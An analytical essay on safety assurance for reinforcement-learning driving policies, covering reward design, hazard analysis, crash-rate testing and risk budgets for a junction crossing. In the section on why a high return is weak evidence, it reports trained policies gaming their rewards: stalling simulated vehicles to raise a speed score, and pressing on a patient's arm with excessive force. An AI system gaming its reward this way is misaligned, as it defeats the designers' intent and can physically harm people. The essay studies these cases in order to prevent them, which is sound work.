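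Reward design still relies on trial and error, which has, if anything, become faster. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes designers who train an agent, observe it and edit the reward by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model does the editing. The model writes several candidate rewards, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best ones. This saves labour, but the tuning can still overfit, and much faster than when a human edits the reward.

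Automating the checks would be more useful for safety. Abouelazm and colleagues consider the loophole check impractical by hand in a domain as complex as driving. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) takes a step toward automation by putting all the reward terms into one formal model, so that software can verify the design before training. This verification depends on the quality of the model, and it would miss Roach's loophole if the model left out the timing of the traffic lights.

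### From requirements to a tested policy

During development, engineers also need to trace each safety requirement through to training and testing. The University of York developed a six-stage method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of safety evidence, and the safety case was large even though the operating conditions were minimal.

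AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and applies the method to a simulated delivery vehicle with two independently driven wheels. The vehicle has to reach a goal with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones in the way, and it has enough energy for 250 time steps.

Stage 1 sets the scope and the safety requirements. Domain knowledge gave a minimum success rate of 60%. A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could put the goods at substantial risk. A collision could damage the vehicle and endanger the workers who recover it. The team turned these findings into three requirements:

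- SR1: the vehicle reaches its destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: it is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
- SR3: it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

SR3 can mean several things. Read literally, it requires only a 10% chance of avoiding a collision, so the vehicle could crash on nine missions out of ten. It could also mean at most a 10% chance of a collision per mission, which is what the team later tested, or at most a 10% chance of any collision over all missions. For 1,000 missions, the last reading limits the chance of a collision to about 1 in 10,000 per mission, which is a thousand times stricter than the limit the team tested. SR2 has a smaller problem. It could refer to a single visit to an unsafe zone, while the hazard study added up all the time spent in unsafe zones.

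In Stage 2, engineers translate the requirements into a form they can implement. Because the policy controls the whole vehicle, the team decided translation was unnecessary, and so missed a good opportunity to fix the wording. It did flag that SR2 and SR3 might conflict with reaching the goal.

Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of the usual datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the system. Under the training plan, all objects were placed at random, and each episode ended at the goal, at a collision or after 500 steps.

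Stage 4 is the training itself. The intended reward is

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

where D is the distance to the goal, β a scaling factor, and $c_t$ a cost of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The numbers 0.6, 20 and 0.1 from the requirements appear nowhere in it. The twenty-first step in an unsafe zone costs the same as the first. Running out of energy costs nothing, and the agent's 48 range readings don't include how much energy is left.

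The paper lists the penalties as −0.1 and −10 and then subtracts them, so as printed, a collision adds 10 to the reward. The trained vehicle avoided most collisions, which suggests that the code had the right sign. Comparing the returns of two drives, one with a collision and one without, would quickly catch this kind of mistake.

In Stage 5, the verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, which it then analysed with model-checking software.

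| Test | Reached goal with energy left | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Random verification trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

The vehicle seemed to meet all three requirements in the random trials, but it failed SR1 and SR2 near the obstacle. The paper therefore advises returning to Stage 3. This is a success for the method because the developers' own test had not revealed the problem.

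The passing results are weaker than they look. A success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 58%. SR2 limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each mission, but the tests report only an average. If half the missions had no steps in those zones and the other half had 31, the average would be 15.5 and half the missions would break the rule. In the developers' test, about a third of the missions ended without an arrival or a collision, presumably because the energy ran out. The reward never penalised running out of energy.

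As printed, two of the formal checks also mistakenly swap the codes for a collision and an arrival, so they require a collision on at least 60% of missions and an arrival on at most 10%. The results suggest that the software checked the intended version. Even so, this one short example has an ambiguous requirement, a reversed sign and two swapped outcomes, and a real car has hundreds of requirements.

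The vehicle did not reach Stage 6, in which engineers put the policy into the complete system and log its errors. They would examine sequences of actions at this stage, because a policy could satisfy its reward by always driving in reverse and still damage the goods.

### Searching a trained policy for hazards

AMLAS-RL relies on someone thinking of the right difficult test. *RL-STPA* offers a more systematic way to find one by adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control as well as failures of parts. Standard STPA examines the individual controllers in a system, but a neural network trained end to end has no separate controllers, so RL-STPA divides the mission into phases. The agent trains on the whole task, and engineers then test each phase separately.

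The worked example is a delivery drone in a forest. The engineers first list the losses to prevent, such as injury or a damaged drone, and the hazards that lead to them, such as flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For each phase they consider four ways in which an action could be unsafe:

- The agent doesn't take it when it should.
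- The agent takes it when it shouldn't.
- The action comes too early or too late.
- The action ends too soon or lasts too long.

They then disturb the simulation to see which of these occur. To test obstacle avoidance, the engineers flew the drone past a single tree 20 times at each wind speed.

| Wind | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

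Even with no wind and a perfect success rate, the drone came closer to the tree than the limit allows. A test that counted only arrivals would have missed this. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, success fell to 90%, mainly because the drone didn't swerve hard enough.

In response to the findings, the engineers added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a penalty for flying too close. They also proposed limiting the drone to familiar obstacles and winds of up to 4.5 m/s. The paper doesn't report how the retrained drone performed, so it's unclear whether these changes helped. The proposed limit is generous, because one failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of just over 20%, and even 20 successes in 20 flights can't rule out a rate of 13%.

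The same method should work for a car. A turn across oncoming traffic has an approach, a wait, a crossing and an exit, and an engineer could vary the road friction, the visibility and the speed of the other cars in each phase.

### Why a high return is weak evidence

A high return doesn't show that a trained policy behaves well, because the return is calculated with the reward function whose adequacy is in question. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but raters found the movements of all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the videos, both of them authors of the paper, but the force figure doesn't depend on their judgment.

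*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a similar case in driving. An early version of a traffic model raised its score for speed by making most of the steered vehicles stall. The remedy was to report the share of vehicles that stalled, the vehicles' average speed compared with real traffic, and how often they left the road.

Even when the reward is sound, engineers have to count the trained policy's crashes directly before release. A little extra progress can offset rare crashes when scores are averaged, as it can with the PDM Score.

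### How far a car must drive without a crash

Suppose a policy crashes λ times per kilometre on average, and crashes are independent of each other. The probability that it drives m kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit λ₀, the test has to be long enough that a policy exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda_0 m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda_0} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda_0}$$

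By the *rule of three*, a car must drive about 1.5 million km without a collision to show that it meets a limit of one collision per 500,000 km. If it has one collision, the required distance rises to about 2.4 million km, and if it has two, to about 3.1 million km.

A policy that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. A policy twice as safe as required has a 22% chance of covering 1.5 million km without a collision, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. To be likely to pass at the first attempt, a policy must therefore be much safer than the company's own limit requires.

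The distances are much longer for deaths. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles (about 440 million km) as the distance needed to show that a car has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, who have one per 100 million miles. Showing that a car meets the European Commission's indicative limit of about one death per 500 million km would take 1.5 billion km without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares classical and Bayesian methods and finds the distances "prohibitively high" in all its examples. One example, based on a study by the research organisation RAND, involves about 5 billion miles of driving and 43 expected deaths, which makes it hard to accept as a way to gather evidence.

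The test kilometres must also have the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the intended use, because the formula assumes they do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company can build up distance on empty roads, where there is little to hit.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* splits the problem into how often a car meets an obstacle and how often its perception then fails. If the car meets one obstacle per 100 km and fails on one in 1,000, it has one failure per 100,000 km. Showing that rate directly takes 300,000 km without a failure. Engineers could instead collect about 3,000 encounters without a failure and measure separately how common obstacles are. If the bound on each rate has 95% confidence, the combined claim has at least 90%. This can require far less driving, but it depends on the collected encounters being as difficult as those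 the car will meet on the road.

### What simulation can replace

At Gigaflow's speed, a simulator could cover 1.5 million km in about 12 minutes, so a team can measure even very low crash rates in the simulated world. A simulator is also the right place to repeat dangerous scenarios, compare two versions of a policy under identical conditions, and reject bad policies, such as one that keeps hitting pedestrians, before they are tested near real people.

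Simulation can't show by itself that the real rate is low. The argument can be put as a sum, which is a simplification and not a published result:

$$\lambda_{\text{real}} = \lambda_{\text{sim}} + \lambda_{\text{missing}}$$

The first term covers crashes that the simulator reproduces correctly, and the second covers those that it omits or makes too rare. More simulated driving reduces uncertainty only about the first term. If engineers allow the second term half of the limit, or one collision per million km, they would need 3 million km without such a collision to show that it is met by driving on real roads alone, which is twice the distance they hoped to avoid.

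Engineers can check the simulator against real driving without waiting for crashes, by comparing braking distances, the gaps that other drivers accept, and how often the cameras miss a pedestrian. They can measure all of these in thousands of kilometres. Good agreement makes a large missing term less plausible, although it is weak evidence about events that nobody has seen. Testing in a second simulator also helps. The Tartu team's runs in CARLA exposed behaviour around stop lines that the training reward had not penalised.

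Simulation is particularly weak for perception. Borg and colleagues found that generating training images in a simulator especially limits the value of the negative examples, which are scenes without a pedestrian. Real streets contain posters, shadows and shop dummies that nobody thought to model. Many training simulators, including the one in Tartu, also give the policy a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so their crash counts exclude perception errors.

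### What to repeat after retraining

*Certified Control* notes that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. Retraining is an extreme case because it can change every parameter in the network. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 300 km a day, would need 50 days to complete a test of 1.5 million km, so a company that updates its policy every month could never finish it.

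If a new policy is trained with the same reward, the designer doesn't need to recalculate the reward's preference order or indifference point. The hazard list and safety requirements also stay valid, as does the proof for a filter that works independently of the policy. The engineers do have to repeat the collision counts, the difficult scenarios and the search for new hazards. They also have to look for loopholes again, because the new policy may exploit one that the old policy missed.

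Repeated testing makes it more likely that some version of a policy will pass by luck. A policy exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If a company retrains it 20 times and each version is still at the limit and gets a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same test scenarios is no better, because engineers will gradually adapt the reward and the training to them. The company should therefore reserve some scenarios for the final candidate, decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and report the versions that failed along with the one that passed.

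## A complete safety definition for one driving task

A driverless car leaves a side street and crosses a two-lane city road. The junction has no traffic lights, traffic on the main road has priority, and a van parked near the corner hides part of the pavement. Before training a policy for this crossing, a designer has to specify ten items of the safety definition. The standards and regulations provide a concept for most of them, but very few values.

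| Item | Source of the concept | What someone still has to decide | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | SOTIF | Limits on weather, speed and view | Simulator, and a check in the car |
| People protected | ISO 26262 | Whether frights and crashes between others count | Simulator, limits |
| Harmful outcomes and severity classes | ISO 26262 | How one class compares with another | Reward, limits |
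| Tolerated frequency for each class | SOTIF, and EU regulation for deaths | The other frequencies, and this junction's share | Limits |
| Behaviour of other road users | IEEE 2846 | Every value | Simulator, filter |
| Areas the sensors cannot see | SOTIF | How often people step out, and how close | Simulator |
| Mix of traffic | SOTIF | Which places and hours count | Simulator, tests |
| Safety against progress | UN rules, in part | Almost everything | Reward, limits |
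| Time step, discount, end of episode | None | Everything | Training algorithm |
| Evidence | SOTIF and the UN rules | Confidence level, number of attempts | Outside training |

Every number in the example is illustrative unless the text gives a source for it.

### Conditions and people

The car drives at no more than 30 km/h, by day or night, on roads that are free of ice and snow and allow it to brake at 6 m/s² or more. The simulator draws its scenes from these conditions, so the policy is not trained outside them. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car also has to enforce its own limits, since no driver is there to notice ice. Training therefore needs to include some crossings where conditions get worse after the car arrives, such as when a second van parks and completely hides the main road. The policy can then learn to wait or turn back.

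A developer who finds the task too dangerous can narrow the conditions in which the system drives. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper reports that changing what the product does usually reduces risk more than any other measure. But if the limit on acceptable risk comes from human accident rates, narrowing the conditions may also make that limit stricter, because human drivers crash less in easy conditions too.

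The definition covers the safety of everyone in and around the car. Draft guidance to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, calls for tests that cover a broad range of real road users' behaviour and characteristics. Training needs to cover the same range, because if every simulated pedestrian is an adult at walking pace, the agent never loses points for hitting a running child.

### From ASIL ratings to frequency budgets

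A HARA would rate a collision at this junction ASIL A to D, or QM. The *quantitative risk norm* of Warg and colleagues instead sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, and engineers divide that frequency among types of incident.

An example from Werling and colleagues shows how much a letter can leave out. A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, which happens about once in 50 hours of driving. They calculate the injury rate as

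$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \times p_{\text{behaviour}} \times p_{\text{collision}} \times p_{\text{injury}}$$

The three probabilities are the chance that the car fails to react, the chance that this leads to a collision, and the chance that the collision is fatal. If the car always crashes when it fails to react, one crash in ten is fatal, and the limit for this scenario is one fatal injury per billion hours, then the car may fail to react in only 5 of every 10 million encounters. Under ISO 26262 the same scenario is only ASIL B, mainly because cars meet it fairly rarely. Engineers can test the failure limit in a simulator by counting how often the car fails to react, which they can't do with an ASIL rating.

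A budget also covers every cause of a crash. Warg and colleagues want faulty hardware, software bugs and limited sensors to count toward one total, whereas ISO 26262 and SOTIF treat them separately. They also object to how a safety goal's ASIL is passed down to the parts that implement it. Thousands of software elements could each carry ASIL A, and the goal would still count as ASIL A, even though each element adds another way to fail. If the design were measured by failure frequency instead, those failures would add up to a higher total.

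Their other main argument is completeness. Nobody can list every dangerous situation, but engineers can define incident types so that any conceivable incident falls into exactly one. This is true, but a type called "collision with a cyclist" includes collisions that nobody has imagined, and engineers still have to estimate how often those will happen.

### The budget for this junction

The example takes its injury classes from ISO 26262. Warg and colleagues add classes for incidents that injure nobody, such as those that dent bodywork or badly frighten a pedestrian, and the example uses one of each.

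| Consequence | Limit for all driving | Limit per billion crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss: within 1 metre of a pedestrian or cyclist at over 10 km/h | 1 per 100 hours | 500,000 |
| Damage only | 1 per 10,000 hours | 5,000 |
| S1, light or moderate injury | 1 per 100,000 hours | 500 |
| S2, severe injury | 1 per million hours | 50 |
| S3, fatal or life-threatening injury | 1 per 10 million hours | 5 |

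Only the S3 limit has a source, the European Commission's indicative criterion for deaths. The criterion is a little stricter when applied to S3, because S3 also includes people who survive. Werling and colleagues instead base their limit on human driving. They require the system's injury rate, multiplied by a safety factor, to stay below the human rate. In their invented example, human drivers have 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, so a safety factor of 2 would set the limit at 75.

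To get from the middle column to the last one, the designer needs the share s of the budget that this type of junction may use, and the number n of such crossings per hour of driving:

$$b_j = \frac{s\,B_j}{n}$$

Here $B_j$ is the hourly limit for class j and $b_j$ is the limit per crossing. With a share of 10% and two crossings per hour, the S3 limit is 0.1 × 0.0000001 / 2, or 5 per billion crossings.

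The next step is to set what percentage of each type of incident leads to each consequence. A real definition would take these percentages from injury-risk curves and accident data.

| Incident | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist at up to 10 km/h | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist at 10–30 km/h | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Collision with another vehicle | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

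The remaining vehicle collisions cause only property damage. A full list would also include crashes that the car causes between other road users, such as a cyclist swerving into a bus. Warg and colleagues expect these to be harder to define, and this example omits them to keep the arithmetic short.

Suppose the designer allows 3,000 vehicle collisions per billion crossings. These use up 3 of the 5 S3 injuries, which leaves 2. Each collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at 10–30 km/h has a 2% chance of causing an S3 injury, so there can be at most 100 of them. The S1 and S2 budgets would allow slightly more, so S3 sets the limit. The safety goal is therefore to keep such collisions below one per 10 million crossings.

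### Other road users and the hidden pavement

The simulated drivers on the main road travel at up to 60 km/h and brake at no more than 8 m/s², and pedestrians move at up to 3 m/s. The best values for these assumptions depend on how the designer uses them. A filter based on safe distances needs the worst case it has to withstand. The simulator needs the frequency of each behaviour, because an agent learns to push in front of other drivers if all of them are polite, and may never leave the side street if all of them are reckless.

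The van is harder to deal with. Suppose the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². It can stop within a distance d if its speed v satisfies

$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6} \le d$$

If someone steps out 6 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) or less. Making that a fixed speed limit beside parked vehicles would not prevent every collision, because someone might step out 1 metre ahead, and the car can't stop in that distance from any useful speed. So the definition also has to specify how often people step out, and at what distance.

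Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, build driving limits from this kind of information. Their framework uses statistics on what other road users do, the car's own abilities and the current conditions to adjust the limits so that accident, injury and fatality rates stay within set criteria. They tested it in simulation with a pedestrian who steps into the road and a vehicle following behind. An earlier poster on the same approach, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, shows that with nobody behind, the car can avoid pedestrians more effectively because it can brake harder without risking a rear-end collision. In the junction example, limiting the braking to 4 m/s² because of a car behind would lower the safe speed from 22 to 19 km/h.

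The example assumes that someone steps out from behind the van without looking in one crossing in 100,000, or 10,000 times per billion crossings. The person is 6 metres ahead in 360 of these cases, 3 metres ahead in 40, and at least 10 metres ahead in the rest. The simulator needs these frequencies because they determine how much a slower approach improves safety.

### Traffic mix, progress and the clock

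The limits apply to an average over all junctions of this type and all the hours when the cars operate. Without a stated mix of junctions and hours, a designer can't tell whether a simulated rate meets a limit.

A policy must first meet every budget. Among policies that do, the one with the shortest average crossing time is best. A parked car causes no injuries at this junction, so the definition also needs a limit on waiting. In this example, at most one crossing in 1,000 may hold up the traffic behind for more than 90 seconds. The UN rules ban unreasonable disruption, which supports having such a limit, but they give no figure. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that overly cautious driving sacrifices mobility, and treats mobility and physical wellbeing as values that developers have to balance.

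Under this rule alone, if a policy causes 3 S3 injuries per billion crossings and the limit is 5, training would favor faster driving until the rate reaches 5. The reward should therefore keep a penalty for each injury, even below the limit. A penalty that rises smoothly with impact speed also avoids a sudden jump at 10 km/h, where one incident type ends and the next begins.

The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.999, a collision 15 seconds after the start keeps 86% of its weight, compared with 22% at a factor of 0.99. The costs that count towards the budgets are undiscounted. An episode ends when the car clears the junction, after two minutes, or ten seconds after a collision. During those ten seconds, the agent earns nothing for progress and loses points for moving, so that it practises staying still when someone may be under the car.

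Five injuries in a billion crossings are too few to train on, so the training limit has to apply to the cases where a person steps out. Per billion crossings, the safety goal allows 100 collisions at over 10 km/h and people step out 10,000 times, so the policy may hit someone at that speed in at most 1% of those cases. If a person steps out in every tenth simulated episode, 10,000 episodes contain 1,000 cases, and a policy at the limit has about ten such collisions. The reward for progress in these episodes has to reflect how rare they are on the road.

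### Evidence before release

Showing directly that the car meets the safety goal would take about 30 million crossings without such a collision, or 15 million hours of driving. The company needs far less testing if it knows how often people step out and at what distances. About 300 representative trials without a collision at over 10 km/h would then show a failure rate below 1%, and the company can run these on a test track with a dummy. If people step out ten times as often as assumed, the permitted failure rate drops to 0.1% and the company needs 3,000 trials. Sensors on ordinary cars could measure this frequency before any driverless car uses the junction.

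The motorway scenario with the partly blocked lane is more common, so its permitted failure rate is much lower. Werling and colleagues estimate that demonstrating this rate would take about 2 million trials without a failure. They split the problem again by giving the car a camera, a radar and a lidar, and having it brake if any two detect the obstacle. In a simplified example with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people in 1,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two miss the same person is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching that estimate by testing the system as a whole would take roughly 100 times as much data.

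This works when one sensor overlooks a pedestrian in plain view. It helps much less at the junction, because the van can hide a pedestrian from all three sensors at once. The car has to protect pedestrians there by limiting its speed.

The company can gather much of the other evidence in simulation. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. For this junction, that should include checking that simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, since nearly every result depends on their behavior.

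### A cautious policy and a quick one

Suppose training produces a cautious policy that passes the van at 4 m/s (14 km/h) and a quick one that passes it at 8 m/s (29 km/h). If someone steps out 6 metres ahead, the cautious car stops in time and the quick car hits them at 23 km/h. If the person steps out 3 metres ahead, the cautious car hits them at 7 km/h and the quick car, which has no time to brake, hits them at 29 km/h.

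The quick policy therefore hits 400 people per billion crossings, and the cautious policy hits 40. But slowing down beside the van surprises drivers behind, so the cautious policy has 3,000 collisions with other vehicles, compared with 1,000 for the quick policy.

| Per billion crossings | Cautious | Quick | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Damage only | 2,667 | 889 | 5,000 |
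| S1 injuries | 339 | 420 | 500 |
| S2 injuries | 31 | 82 | 50 |
| S3 injuries | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| All collisions | 3,040 | 1,400 | None |
| Average crossing time | 14 s | 10 s | None |

The quick policy fails on S2 and S3, and the cautious one passes. Without severity classes the result would be the opposite, because the quick policy has fewer than half as many collisions. It would score better under a reward with a flat collision penalty or an acceptance criterion based on total accidents. Near misses are the easiest of these events to measure, but they wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because both policies are within the near-miss limit.

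The junction's share of the budget matters just as much. If the developer raises it from 10% to 20%, every limit doubles and the quick policy passes, although its driving has not changed. A change in the traffic mix can have a similar effect. If the fleet adds an equal number of night crossings on empty streets, the quick policy's S3 rate falls from 9 to 4.5 per billion. The policy then passes every limit, although anyone crossing by day faces the same danger as before.

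At a junction beside a school, people might step out five times as often. The cautious policy would still pass, with 495 S1 injuries against a limit of 500. The quick policy would cause 41 S3 injuries per billion crossings.

But the cautious policy isn't the best available. A car that passes the van at 6 m/s can stop for someone 6 metres ahead, so it hits only the 40 people who step out 3 metres ahead, and hits them at about 22 km/h. If it has 2,000 collisions with other vehicles, it causes about 2.8 S3 injuries per billion crossings, slightly fewer than the cautious policy, and it crosses faster. However, 0.8 of those S3 injuries are to people on foot or on bicycles, who suffer none under the cautious policy. A designer who wants to give those people priority needs a separate limit on harm to them.

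### Who should set the tolerated risk

Developers make most of these decisions today. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the usual sequence under ISO 21448. The developer chooses a benchmark, such as accident statistics or a comparable system, derives an acceptance criterion from it, and turns the criterion into validation targets. The draft UN guidance on the "competent and careful" driver, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, leaves manufacturers similar freedom.

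Leaving part of this to developers makes good practical sense. They know what their sensors can do, and Werling and colleagues note that engineers may have to move budget between scenarios as they learn how the system performs. But developers also benefit from a faster car, and in the example, a developer could approve the quick policy by changing one percentage.

A regulator could set the same limits for every company, so that a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a reckless one. Existing rules are not specific enough to do this. As Nolte, Brettin and colleagues explain, the EU regulation and UN Regulation No. 157 treat risk as unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, but neither defines risk itself. A manufacturer therefore can't tell from these rules whether frightening a cyclist counts as a risk.

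Publishing a number of tolerated deaths is politically uncomfortable. Warg and colleagues concede that their method may seem controversial because it in effect permits killing and injuring a certain number of people per hour of operation. They reply that current standards do the same less visibly. That seems right, and it is a reason to publish the number, because people can't object to a limit they haven't seen.

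ISO's definition of unreasonable risk refers to societal moral concepts, which gives the public a strong claim to set the limits. People accept risks when they see enough benefit, as Nolte, Brettin and colleagues note, though their willingness can depend on how experts describe the risk. Few people could say whether 5 injuries per billion crossings is too many, but they could more easily choose between the two policies. Per billion crossings, the quick policy saves about 1.1 million hours and causes six more fatal or life-threatening injuries. Most of the people who save time are in cars, and nearly all of those who suffer these injuries under the quick policy are on foot or on bicycles, so a survey of passengers alone would be a poor basis for the limits.

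A regulator should probably set the risk budget for each severity class after public consultation, with a separate limit for people outside the car. Developers could then divide the budget among junctions and other situations, and choose technical settings such as the time step. They should have to publish how they divide it, and the regulator should cap the risk at any one junction, so that a company can't offset a dangerous crossing beside a school with thousands of safe ones elsewhere.
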